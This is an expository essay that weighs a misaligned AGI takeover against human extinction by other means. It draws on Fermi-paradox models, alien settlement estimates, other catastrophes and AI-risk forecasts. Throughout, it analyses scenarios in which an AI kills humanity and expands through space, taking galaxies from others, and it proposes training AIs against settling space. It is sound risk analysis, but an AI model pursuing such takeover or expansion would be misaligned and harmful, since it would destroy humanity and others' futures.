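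Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising around a given star is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in a trillion trillion. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, so we would expect about 250 civilisations in the first case, while in the second the galaxy is almost certainly empty apart from us. The average of the two cases is about 125 civilisations, which makes it look very strange that we see no sign of others, even though there is a 50% chance that the second case is true.

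Sandberg and his co-authors estimated the number of civilisations using a range of values for every factor. The rate at which life begins is uncertain by at least 100 orders of magnitude, because life may need a long sequence of molecules to come together by chance. In their model, the average number of civilisations in the Milky Way is 27 million, yet there is a 53% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 30% chance that we are alone in the visible universe. When they instead sampled each factor from other researchers' published estimates, which tend to be optimistic, there was still a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and an 8% chance that we are alone in the visible universe.

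The region we can reach is larger than the Milky Way and smaller than the visible universe, so in the paper's main model the chance that it contains no other civilisation is between 30% and 53%. This doesn't fully settle whether an AGI would have anyone to harm, because a civilisation might arise there later or arrive from outside.

If nobody ever appeared beyond Earth, a misaligned AGI could spread to the edge of the reachable universe without hurting anyone elsewhere. The only loss out there would be the future that people, or whatever evolved after them, might have built.

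### Hanson's expanding civilisations

In 2021, Robin Hanson and three co-authors asked why we are here so early, and their answer pointed to a more crowded universe. Small red stars can burn for trillions of years. If their planets stay habitable for that long, most civilisations should arise in the distant future. Our early arrival is even more surprising if intelligence requires several unlikely "hard steps". On a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth, with six hard steps needed, only (1/10)^6, or one millionth, of the total chance of intelligence appearing falls in the first tenth of that time.

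Hanson argues that the distant future will have no room for new civilisations. In his model, some civilisations, which he calls "grabby", expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent anyone else from evolving there. If they will soon fill the universe, every young civilisation has to appear before then, and the time at which we appeared is ordinary. The model implies that a civilisation from Earth would meet another in roughly 200 million to two billion years, and that each would hold between 100,000 and ten million galaxies by the time it had neighbours on all sides.

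Critics compare this with the Doomsday argument, which infers that humanity will die out soon because we would otherwise be among the very first of all the people who ever live. Whether such reasoning supports Hanson's model depends on whom we compare ourselves with. If grabby civilisations are coming, we look typical of young civilisations still on their home planets, which supports the model. But nearly everyone who ever lives would then belong to a grabby civilisation, so we would look extremely unusual among them, which undermines it.

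Another possible solution to the puzzle is that planets around red stars are poor places for life. They orbit so close that flares may strike them, and one side may always face the star. The Center on Long-Term Risk tested Hanson's reasoning with a wide range of assumptions, including that one, and found about an 85% chance that no grabby civilisation will ever appear in the part of the universe we could affect. Someone certain that long-lived stars can support advanced life would instead conclude that one probably will appear.

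### Finnveden and the self-indication assumption

Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, used our existence as evidence in a different way in a 2019 estimate. He relied on the *self-indication assumption*, which weights hypotheses by the number of observers like us that they imply.

Suppose a coin toss decided how many civilisations like ours the universe contains, one for heads and a thousand for tails. Someone who accepts self-indication concludes from their own existence that tails is a thousand times as likely as heads. The main alternative, the *self-sampling assumption*, treats us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist. It leaves the odds even here, since someone like us exists either way.

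The choice would also change the last section's conclusion about re-evolution, because self-indication removes the correction that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made for the selection effect. Without that correction, a typical wait of half a billion years fits the date we evolved 90 times better than a typical wait of 100 billion years. Intelligence then looks much more likely to return after a pathogen kills all humans.

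Bostrom pointed out an odd consequence of the self-indication assumption. In his example, physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. They are about to run an experiment to choose between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. Many people find this absurd. But the self-sampling assumption also has strange consequences, including the Doomsday argument, and philosophers haven't agreed on a replacement for either assumption.

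Self-indication alone would fill the sky with civilisations. The empty sky puts a limit on this, because if expanding civilisations were very common, one of them would have taken our galaxy before we evolved. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, showed how tightly these two considerations squeeze the answer. If *x* is the average number of expanding civilisations that would have had time to reach a given place by now, the chance that none has done so is e^(−x). Starting with equal belief in every power of ten, the result for *x* is the probability density

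p(x) = e^(−x)

so the average value of *x* is 1. A question that was open across many orders of magnitude ends up with an answer close to one arrival per place. On average, half of all space would already belong to someone.

Finnveden combined the self-indication assumption with a simulation in which civilisations spread at 80% of light speed and whoever arrives first keeps the space. He found that others would hold about 95% of the reachable universe by the time anyone from Earth got there. If we never came, others would eventually reach about 70% of the remaining 5%, and about 30% would stay empty for ever. *Other civilizations would claim 84% of our cosmic resources* (Riché, 2025) gives the split more exactly as 64% and 36%. When Finnveden varied his assumptions about planets and travel, the share that others would eventually reach ranged from about half to about four-fifths.

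### The loss from extinction and the loss from a takeover

On Finnveden's figures, of every 1,000 galaxies that something from Earth could reach, alien civilisations would already hold 950 when we arrived, and we would get the other 50. If humanity died out and nobody from Earth came, alien civilisations would eventually settle 35 of those 50, and 15 would stay empty.

Suppose that an alien civilisation would do as much good with a galaxy as a human one, and that a misaligned AGI would do none. Extinction then loses 15 galaxies' worth of value. An AGI takeover loses all 50, because the AGI occupies the 35 that aliens would have used as well as the 15 that nobody would. The ratio is

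50 / 15 ≈ 3.3

With the exact split, it is 2.8. At the ends of the range it would be 2 or 5.

The harm to the aliens themselves is smaller than this ratio may suggest. Without anyone from Earth, they would end up with 985 of the 1,000 galaxies, and the AGI would take 35 of those, or less than 4%. A human civilisation would take the same 35 but would do something good with them, which the AGI, on this assumption, would not.

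Intelligence might also evolve again on Earth after the pathogen. The three equally likely waits in the last section would give this a 32% chance. If the new species then did as well as we would have, the expected loss from the pathogen would fall from 15 galaxies to about 10, making the AGI nearly five times as bad. But a species that started hundreds of millions of years late would have less space left to settle, because others would have taken more of it, so the AGI would be somewhere between 3.3 and 5 times as bad.

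All of this changes if the universe might be empty. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Finnveden's crowded universe is real and that nobody else will ever appear. In the empty universe humanity could have all 1,000 galaxies, and extinction and takeover both lose every one. The average losses are

extinction: (1,000 + 15) / 2 = 507.5

takeover: (1,000 + 50) / 2 = 525

The takeover is now only about 3% worse. The average depends mostly on the case where the universe is otherwise empty, because far more would be lost, and in that case how humanity ends affects no one else.

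### Riché and the choices of distant copies

Riché argues that we should still act mainly as if the universe is crowded. His argument depends on *evidential decision theory*, in which the right act is the one you would be most glad to learn you had done. In the more familiar *causal decision theory*, the right act is the one with the best effects.

The two theories disagree when someone else is thinking exactly as you are. For example, you and a perfect copy of you might sit in separate rooms, where each can either keep £1 or give the other £10. A causal decision theorist keeps the £1, because that choice can't affect what the copy does. An evidential decision theorist gives, because a copy that reasons identically will almost certainly make the same choice, so giving is evidence that you will receive £10.

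If the universe is infinite, it presumably contains exact copies of everyone. Cook's study cites an estimate that the nearest copy of you is about 10^(10^29) metres away, a number with too many digits to write out. We can't affect these copies, but on the evidential view our choice is still evidence about theirs, so we should count the results of all the identical choices together.

This puts more weight on the crowded universe, which contains more civilisations like ours in any large volume. Suppose it contains 1,000 times as many as the empty one. Each copy there has only 50 galaxies at stake, but there are 1,000 copies for every one in the empty universe. The totals become

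extinction: 1,000 + 1,000 × 15 = 16,000

takeover: 1,000 + 1,000 × 50 = 51,000

and the takeover is about 3.2 times as bad again. Evidential decision theory therefore leads to much the same decisions here as self-indication, without claiming that the crowded universe is more probable. Anyone who accepts both has to be careful not to count the copies twice. The result also depends on adding up the value in all the copies' futures. Someone who cares about the average quality of lives should act as if a crowded universe is unlikely, according to Center on Long-Term Risk.

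Riché applied this method to Cook's model and estimated that other civilisations would recover at least 84% of humanity's share if we never used it. Extinction would then lose at most 16% of that share, while a takeover by a worthless AGI would lose all of it, which is more than six times as bad. The 84% figure is approximate because he measured areas on Cook's published graphs to get it. He guessed that stars burning out before anyone arrived might lower it to about 79%. He also noted that it leaves out the chance of another civilisation evolving on Earth, which would raise it.

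He concludes that people who want to improve the long-term future should put less effort into preventing nuclear war and pandemics, and more into making sure whatever leaves Earth has good values. He suggests training early AIs to prefer not to settle space. If such an AI were misaligned and killed everyone, it might at least leave the galaxies to others. Developers could remove the preference later if the AI proved trustworthy.

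Riché says his claim is mostly wrong under causal decision theory. The share that others would recover falls below 50% on Cook's starting assumptions and below 1% on Finnveden's. He adds that even someone unsure which theory is right should probably follow evidential decision theory, because much more depends on each choice under it. This is hard to accept, because the same reasoning would favour any theory, however doubtful, under which enough was at stake. Pascal's wager has the same problem.

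His conclusion about priorities also applies only to the long-term future. Aliens who settle our galaxies in a billion years would not help the eight billion people killed by a nuclear war or a pandemic.

### Whether aliens would do any better

We have assumed so far that aliens would make as good use of a galaxy as we would. They might, because play, curiosity and affection were useful to our ancestors and may have been useful to theirs. A species also has to cooperate on a large scale to build starships, but it could do that through strict obedience or through loyalty only to its own kind. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that settlement by extraterrestrials may well be worse than settlement by our descendants, who would be more likely to share our values.

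Let *a* be the value of a galaxy in alien hands, where a human one is worth 1 and the AGI's is worth nothing. If others recover a share *r* of our space, the AGI is worse than extinction by the ratio

1 / (1 − r × a)

| Value of an alien galaxy | Others recover 70% | Others recover 84% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

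Most of the difference disappears if aliens are half as good as we are, and almost all of it disappears if they are a fifth as good, which is Nikola's guess. If aliens would do as much harm as we would do good, a barren AGI that kept them out would be better than an empty Earth.

An alien civilisation that can cross between galaxies has presumably built advanced AI, and may have lost control of it. If half of all expanding civilisations are misaligned AIs that create nothing of value, an alien galaxy is worth at most 0.5 on average, and a takeover on Earth is only about 1.5 times as bad as extinction. The more dangerous someone thinks AGI is for any species that builds it, the less they can count on aliens to make good use of what we leave behind.

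A takeover also might not lead to expansion. The AGI might have a short-term goal, break down without people to maintain it, or have been trained not to expand. If half of takeovers led to expansion and the rest left the galaxies free for others, the average takeover would lose 32.5 of our 50 galaxies and be about 2.2 times as bad as extinction. If one in ten takeovers led to expansion, the average would be only 1.2 times as bad.

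Finnveden's rule that the first to arrive keeps the space also matters. A civilisation that has held a galaxy for a million years would have had time to build defences, and the AGI's probes would arrive small and far from home. If the rule holds, the aliens who already hold 95% of the reachable universe would contain the AGI, and the catastrophe would be bounded. If defence were hard, the AGI might take another 50 galaxies from its neighbours, which would make the outcome nearly seven times as bad as extinction. But the neighbours might also take galaxies from the AGI, and if they took half of its original 50, the ratio would drop to 1.7. An older civilisation with a hundred times as many galaxies seems more likely to win such a war than a newcomer, though nobody knows whether size would decide it.

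### What the silent sky says about AI takeovers elsewhere

Some people suspect that we see no sign of other civilisations because they build AI and it destroys them. This explanation works only if the AI then stays at home or soon stops working. An AI that killed its makers and then surrounded star after star with energy collectors would be as easy to see as any other expanding civilisation, and it could have reached us just as easily.

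The silence therefore counts against the idea that many civilisations have arisen near us and lost control of expanding AIs, and equally against the idea that many kept control and expanded. Either few civilisations develop AGI, or something usually keeps them and their machines from spreading.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* favours the first explanation. When we see no sign of other civilisations, we should lower our estimates most for the factors we were least certain about. The chance of life and intelligence arising is uncertain by 100 orders of magnitude or more, while the lifespan of a civilisation is uncertain by only about seven. The lack of any sign is therefore mostly evidence that life or intelligence is rare, and hardly any evidence about whether civilisations destroy themselves.

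Self-indication supports the opposite conclusion. It favours a universe with many civilisations like ours, and since we see no sign of them, most must fail to expand. In one of Cook's simulated worlds that fits our situation especially well, only about 2.5% of civilisations like ours ever become grabby. The other 97.5% might die in wars or pandemics, lose control of an AI that then fails to expand, or prefer to stay where they are. Someone who accepts self-indication has some reason to fear for humanity's future, but also some reason to doubt that a misaligned AGI would spread far beyond Earth.

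The lack of any sign of other civilisations in the Milky Way is limited evidence, because if an AI had taken over the galaxy three billion years ago, nobody would be here to notice. Any species that evolves on a planet will therefore find its own galaxy unoccupied. Other galaxies are better evidence, because we could exist even if something had taken them over. Astronomers have searched some nearby ones and found no sign of a civilisation.

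Even then, a fast enough AI would give almost no warning. Of all the places whose light has had time to reach us, a share equal to the cube of the AI's speed, as a fraction of light speed, are so close that its probes would have arrived too. From this Olson derived a simple result under self-indication. If expanding civilisations travel at speed *v*, the chance that at least one is visible from Earth is

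1 − v³/c³

This is 88% at half the speed of light, 49% at 80% and 3% at 99%. If a search of the entire sky found none, then by Olson's reasoning the estimated number of such civilisations would fall to v³/c³ of its previous value. That would cut the estimate to an eighth at half the speed of light but barely change it at 99%. If astronomers did find a sphere of dimmed galaxies, they might be unable to tell whether the builders were still alive inside it or had been the first to die.

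## How AGI compares with other long-run catastrophes

An AGI that expanded through space could take galaxies that other civilisations would have used, which no asteroid, war or pandemic on Earth could do. People would probably survive some of those hazards, but only small animals would survive others, leaving less time for intelligence to return. In a few cases the damage would persist or spread.

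### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

A large asteroid would kill mostly by blocking sunlight. The impact throws dust and soot high into the atmosphere, which stops plants growing for months or years, and the animals that depend on them starve. A supervolcano releases sulphur, which forms a haze that reflects sunlight and cools the planet for several years.

People would have a better chance than the dinosaurs had, because people store food and can produce some of it without sunlight. If humans died out anyway, small land animals and much of the life in the sea would probably survive, as they did 66 million years ago. The sky would clear long before anything new evolved, and Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, about fifteen times as long as small mammals took to give rise to us.

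*Not all x-risk is the same* lists large asteroids, with a question mark, among the events that would destroy more than humanity. Any such impact would kill other animals, but Sloan and colleagues found that one large enough to end all life is extremely unlikely.

Our own history suggests that natural hazards rarely wipe out a species like ours. Humans have lasted about 3,000 centuries. If nature had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone in each of them, the chance of our getting this far would have been

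0.999^3000 ≈ 5%

If the natural extinction risk were 0.01% per century, humanity would have had a 74% chance of surviving its roughly 300,000 years so far. According to a New York Review of Books review of *The Precipice*, Ord put the total natural risk at no more than one in 10,000 per century, nearly all of it from supervolcanoes. Inferring a low risk from our own survival is flawed, because a species that had died out couldn't make the calculation. The same flaw spoils estimates of how often intelligence evolves. However, astronomers can count craters on the Moon and track asteroids directly, and that evidence doesn't depend on our having survived.

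### Nuclear war and climate change

Ord estimated that nuclear blasts and fires would kill 250 million people, according to The New York Review of Books. This is far fewer than implied when people sometimes say that the world has enough nuclear weapons to kill everyone several times over. The Hiroshima bomb killed 140,000 people, and today's arsenals have about 200,000 times its power, so multiplying the two gives nearly 30 billion deaths. Ord rejected this calculation because most people don't live packed together in a city centre, and because large bombs kill fewer people for their power than small ones. Deadly fallout over the whole planet would take an arsenal about ten times the present size.

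Smoke is the greater danger, because it could block sunlight as dust from an asteroid impact does and ruin harvests for years. Ord thought that even then New Zealand would probably keep most of its technology and institutions, which fits RAND's finding that some people would survive. Many large wild animals might not survive, but the smoke would eventually fall out of the air, and other species would have plenty of time to recover.

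Climate change is roughly the reverse of a pathogen that infects only people, because it already threatens many species that can't move or adapt fast enough, while people can build, irrigate and migrate. Ord thought a remnant of humanity could survive even 20 °C of warming.

A runaway greenhouse effect would be much worse, because the oceans would boil away, as probably happened on Venus. It would kill nearly everything on Earth and leave no time for life to start again. But Earth kept its oceans in the distant past, when its air held far more carbon dioxide. Ord concluded that people probably can't cause a runaway greenhouse, though he wasn't certain. The strong industrial greenhouse gases that worried RAND would be a more likely way to overheat the planet on purpose.

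### Engineered pandemics and mirror bacteria

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, but Europe had recovered by the sixteenth century. An engineered virus might be worse, because its makers could combine traits that seldom occur together in nature. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a cult asking a superhuman AI for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and can be spread by people without symptoms, as Covid can. Nobody knows whether such a virus is possible. But scientists in the 2000s accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and one strain of the myxoma virus kills nearly every European rabbit it infects.

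Few groups would want to release it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that Nielsen discusses, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists. Its leaders tried to start an apocalypse with nerve gas and biological weapons, and they killed dozens of people. Nielsen fears that AI will give the next such group the competence that Aum lacked.

Even if such a virus killed everyone, it would leave evolution more to work with than any other way humanity might die out.

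Mirror bacteria could leave much less alive, though nobody has made one. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each such molecule. Immune systems recognise bacteria by the shapes of their molecules and break them down with enzymes that fit those shapes, so they might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses and amoebae that prey on ordinary bacteria would have the same trouble. A mirror bacterium couldn't digest most ordinary food, but it could live on simple nutrients that have no handedness, or make its own food if someone built it to photosynthesise.

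In December 2024 the biologist Kate Adamala and dozens of colleagues warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, other animals and plants. They thought that making one was at least a decade away, and they wanted nobody to try or to fund the attempt unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of the scientists had been working towards parts of mirror life, and Nielsen reports that they publicly gave up that work. The companies trying to build AGI would have to give up a great deal more. The scientists' sacrifice was fairly small because curiosity had driven their work and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell.

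Unlike a virus, which dies out with its hosts, mirror bacteria might survive in the soil and the sea for as long as Earth stays habitable. Any later intelligent species would have to evolve alongside them, but its chances would be better than under a hostile AGI. Some animals and plants would probably resist infection better than others, some microbes might evolve to feed on mirror cells, and natural selection would have hundreds of millions of years to spread those traits. The bacteria would evolve too, but they couldn't identify a species that might become intelligent and stop it, as an AGI could.

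### Vacuum decay

The most complete catastrophe on the list is a bubble of lower-energy space, which Bostrom imagined a particle experiment could create. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, such a bubble could also form naturally, much as ice can start to form in very pure water that has stayed liquid below freezing point. Particles inside the bubble would have different properties, so the chemistry that life depends on would probably be impossible. The bubble would expand at almost the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming.

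We can't conclude that catastrophes that sterilise whole planets are rare just because Earth has escaped them, since nobody is left to observe the places that didn't. In 2005, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark used Earth's age to limit how often they could happen. Suppose that such events destroyed any given place about once every 100 million years. A planet that formed a billion years later than another would then be e^10, or about 22,000, times less likely to last until observers evolved on it, so nearly all observers would live on the oldest planets. Earth formed some nine billion years after the Big Bang, when many other planets already existed, so such events must be much rarer than that. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that catastrophes from outside Earth that would sterilise it happen no more than about once in a billion years.

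That is at most one chance in ten million per century, and the true rate could be far lower or zero.

Vacuum decay would also do more harm than an AGI takeover. In Finnveden's scenario of a crowded universe, an AGI from Earth would get only 50 of every 1,000 reachable galaxies, because aliens would hold the rest. A bubble of vacuum decay that started here would destroy all 1,000. Even if vacuum decay is therefore 20 times as bad, a one in ten million chance of it is only as bad as a one in 500,000 chance of an AGI takeover. Nobody knows a way to prevent natural vacuum decay, so there is no reason to spend effort on it.

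The table compares these hazards with a misaligned AGI and a humanity that never leaves Earth. The entries are judgements about severe versions of each scenario.

| Hazard | Would people survive? | Would other complex life? | Could intelligence return in time? | Does the damage persist or spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | Probably some | Yes, mostly small or marine animals | Possibly | No |
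| Supervolcano | Very probably | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Nuclear war | Very probably some | Yes, with losses among large animals | Possibly | No |
| Engineered pandemic | Probably some | Yes, nearly all | Best chance of any | No, the virus dies with its hosts |
| Mirror bacteria | Uncertain | Perhaps only some species | Possibly, but later | Persists on Earth |
| Extreme climate change | Probably some | Yes, with heavy losses | Possibly | Lasts up to thousands of years |
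| Runaway greenhouse | No | No | No | Permanent on Earth |
| Vacuum decay | No | No | No | Spreads at about light speed |
| Humanity never leaves Earth | Yes, for a long time | Until the Sun grows too bright | Perhaps, if people die out early | Stays on Earth |
| Misaligned AGI that keeps running | Uncertain | Depends on its industry and aims | Only if it allows it | Persists and may spread |

A reader of *Not all x-risk is the same* ranked the catastrophes differently, with the end of all life on Earth as worse than an AGI takeover that spread across space. The reader's reasons were that an AGI would carry on some human thoughts and values, and might not treat aliens as it had treated us. Self-replicating machines with no intelligence would do neither, so the reader ranked them as worse still. This ordering makes sense for someone who thinks an AGI might be a decent successor. But if what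 the AGI builds has no value, its intelligence only makes it better at keeping everyone else out.

### The risk of never building AGI

If humanity never left Earth, it could lose most of its future without anyone dying early. The brightening Sun would kill plants, animals and people in about a billion years unless people learned to shade the planet or leave it. This is the basis for the claim that refusing to build AGI is itself an existential risk.

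Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, gives a careful version of the worry. He accepts that AGI might destroy us, but points out that a civilisation that avoids every risky technology might also avoid the one it needs to survive. AGI could speed up science enough to prevent some other disaster. He mentions an estimate by the astrophysicist Richard Gott that makes the deadline look much closer than the Sun does. Gott assumed that we are seeing our species at a random point in its existence. There is then a 95% chance that we are somewhere in the middle 95% of it, so the time left is between 1/39 and 39 times the time already past. For a species 200,000 years old, this gives

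200,000 / 39 ≈ 5,100 years

200,000 × 39 = 7.8 million years

Gott's method ignores everything we know about our species except its age, so it is weak evidence. But Ord's figure for natural hazards supports a similar conclusion. At a risk of one in 10,000 per century, a species lasts about a million years on average, and its chance of lasting a billion years is practically zero. If humanity gave up advanced technology, it would very probably die out long before the Sun threatened life on Earth. Another species might then have the chance to develop the technology that humans had given up.

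People may not need AGI to protect life from asteroids or a brightening Sun. They reached the Moon using computers far weaker than a modern phone, and they can already look for dangerous asteroids. If the Sun were 10% brighter, keeping Earth's sunlight at today's level would mean blocking about 9% of it. Earth's disc covers about 128 million square kilometres, so the shade would need an area of at least 12 million. Building it over 1.1 billion years would mean adding about one hectare a year. A shade far from Earth would have to be somewhat larger, and most of the work would be replacing worn-out parts, but a patient civilisation might manage it without a superintelligence.

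People who refuse AGI can also change their minds. Their grandchildren could build it if they understood it better, unless someone had made the refusal irreversible. A misaligned AGI that took over would leave no such choice. So the strong form of the objection applies to a ban that no later generation could lift, and most people who want to slow down are asking for much less than that.

For a temporary delay, the cosmic cost is tiny. In a 2003 paper called "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated that every second without space settlement wastes an enormous number of possible lives. He drew the opposite conclusion from the one this suggests. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years to someone who wants to maximise total happiness. The reachable universe also shrinks while people wait,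 but a delay of 50 years would cost only

3 × 50 / 16.5 billion ≈ 9 × 10^−9

of its volume, or about one part in 110 million.

The dangers people would face while waiting are a much larger drawback. Ord puts the total risk over a century at one in six, including 10% from AI, which leaves about 6.7% for everything else, or 3.3% over 50 years. If a well-aligned AGI would remove all of that danger as soon as it arrived, waiting 50 years would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk from AI by more than 3.3 percentage points, say from 10% to 6%. But if the other disasters would mostly kill only people, intelligence might evolve again afterwards. If each of them therefore counts for 0.3 of an AI catastrophe, a reduction of one point is enough to justify waiting.

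The answer is very different for someone who cares only about people alive today. Around 60 million people die each year. If AGI would end nearly all of those deaths at once, each year of delay would mean up to 60 million more deaths, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives in expectation. A one-point reduction would then justify a delay of little more than a year, compared with Bostrom's ten million years. The assumption that AGI would end these deaths immediately favours haste about as strongly as any assumption could.

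### How likely each catastrophe is

Ord's 2020 estimates, which are his own judgements about the following hundred years, are still the usual starting point. According to the New York Review of Books, he gave unaligned AI a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe, engineered pandemics one in 30, nuclear war and climate change one in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics one in 10,000. Ord admitted that the case for AI was the most speculative of the major risks in his book. The evidence about asteroids is much firmer, but it shows that the risk is small. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of these hazards, also separates how likely each risk is from how robust the evidence for it is.

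In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament on the same risks with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. Mandel reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and nuclear weapons a 0.074% chance. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance, and the median nuclear expert gave nuclear weapons 0.55%. The experts' estimates were much higher than the superforecasters', but in both groups the estimate for AI was a little over five times the estimate for nuclear weapons.

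The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill more than 10% of people within five years, the reverse of their ranking for extinction. Their median forecasts for such a catastrophe by 2100 were 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. Dividing their median extinction forecasts by these figures suggests, very roughly, that about one in 50 nuclear catastrophes of that size would end in extinction, compared with about one in six AI catastrophes. The superforecasters therefore seem to have expected what RAND later found about nuclear war.

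The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the groups' answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that they were about equally accurate. This doesn't help settle their disagreement about 2100. Accuracy about the next three years may also be weak evidence of accuracy about extinction.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains the Forecasting Research Institute's newest forecasts, from a panel it surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses so fast that it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In the fast case, the experts put the risk of such a catastrophe from all causes at 15% and attributed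 about two-thirds of it to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow case.

Some panellists thought that by then AI would play a part in any catastrophe, while others treated the older dangers as separate. This disagreement affects comparisons between AI and pandemics. If a cult uses an AI to design a virus, one forecaster may count the deaths under AI and another under pandemics, although the choice makes no difference to which other species survive.

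AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, researchers estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which gives the question's wording, reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from a year earlier. The question has no deadline, and its definition could include a future in which everyone lives comfortably but powerlessly under an AI.

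About 10% of the invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. Publishing papers on machine learning also doesn't give researchers special knowledge of how a species might die out. Small changes in wording can change their answers by decades. They expected an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the even chance at 2098.

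Some people closer to the work give higher figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Before a discussion at a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question that specified "unimpeded" development, and the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. People who worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event, and perhaps more likely to take a job like Hubinger's.

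| Who gave the estimate | What would count | By when | Chance from AI |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Within 100 years | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No deadline | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
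| Expert panel, 2026, fast progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction | Within 10 years | Over 10% |

The three figures of exactly 10% describe three different events. None of them is the chance that AI ends the possibility of later life. To get from one to the other, someone would have to estimate how often an AI catastrophe kills everyone and how often the AI then keeps running and stops any successor. Suppose that the panel's 10% is right for a fast world, that one in six such catastrophes ends in extinction, as the 2022 superforecasters implied, and that half of those involve an AGI that persists. The chance is then

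10% × 1/6 × 1/2 ≈ 0.8%

The last factor is invented for illustration, and the calculation leaves out the possibility of an AI that rules over living people and allows no rivals. But it shows how far a headline figure can be from the answer to this question.

### What a larger weight changes

On Ord's figures, AI is about three times as large a risk as engineered pandemics, at 10% compared with 3.3%. Now suppose that a pandemic that ended humanity would destroy only 0.3 of what a misaligned AGI would destroy, the weight that follows from Nikola's guesses about re-evolution. The pandemic risk becomes

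3.3% × 0.3 ≈ 1%

and AI is ten times as large. A threefold difference has become a tenfold one without any change in how likely either disaster is.

The result depends heavily on the weight. If intelligence has a 32% chance of evolving again, as in the earlier example with three equally likely waiting times, the pandemic's weight is 0.68 and AI's weighted risk is only about four and a half times the pandemic's. If half of AI catastrophes also killed only people and left other life free, the ratio would fall from ten to about six and a half even with Nikola's weight.

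Harling also used Ord's figures as probabilities of human extinction, but Aird pointed out that Ord had estimated existential catastrophe, which is broader. Ord's 3.3% includes pandemics after which a few million people survive but never rebuild. Those survivors would still occupy the place chimpanzees' descendants might have taken, so a discount for re-evolution wouldn't clearly apply. His 10% for AI likewise includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Multiplying either figure by 0.3 or 1 therefore treats it as something slightly different from what Ord estimated.

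Suppose that the tenfold difference is right all the same. It still doesn't follow that AI should get ten times the money, because the benefit of spending depends on how much of the risk the money would remove:

benefit = weight × risk × share of the risk removed

Imagine that another $100 million would remove one part in 10,000 of the AI risk, or one part in 1,000 of the pandemic risk. The benefits are

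AI: 1 × 10% × 1/10,000 = 0.001%

pandemics: 0.3 × 3.3% × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.001%

and the two are equal. This could easily happen if scientists know which air filters and vaccines to buy but disagree about how to make an AGI safe. The balance would also shift as either field grew and used up its cheapest opportunities.

Nielsen argues that much alignment research speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities by making AI more useful and profitable, while doing little about the weapons that a powerful AI could help people invent. If he is right about a particular project, that project increases the risk, and giving AI a larger weight makes the project look worse.

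Pandemic work also has benefits that the formula leaves out, because better vaccines and early warning systems would save people from ordinary outbreaks. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today would give the two kinds of extinction almost the same weight, since both kill everyone.

Giving extra weight to risks that could also kill other species wouldn't change what someone does if they already think AI is the largest risk and the best one to work on. The extra weight may be more useful for choosing between projects in a single field. A biologist deciding what to guard against might reasonably give mirror bacteria more attention than a human-only virus that was equally likely to kill everyone, because the bacteria could kill chimpanzees as well.
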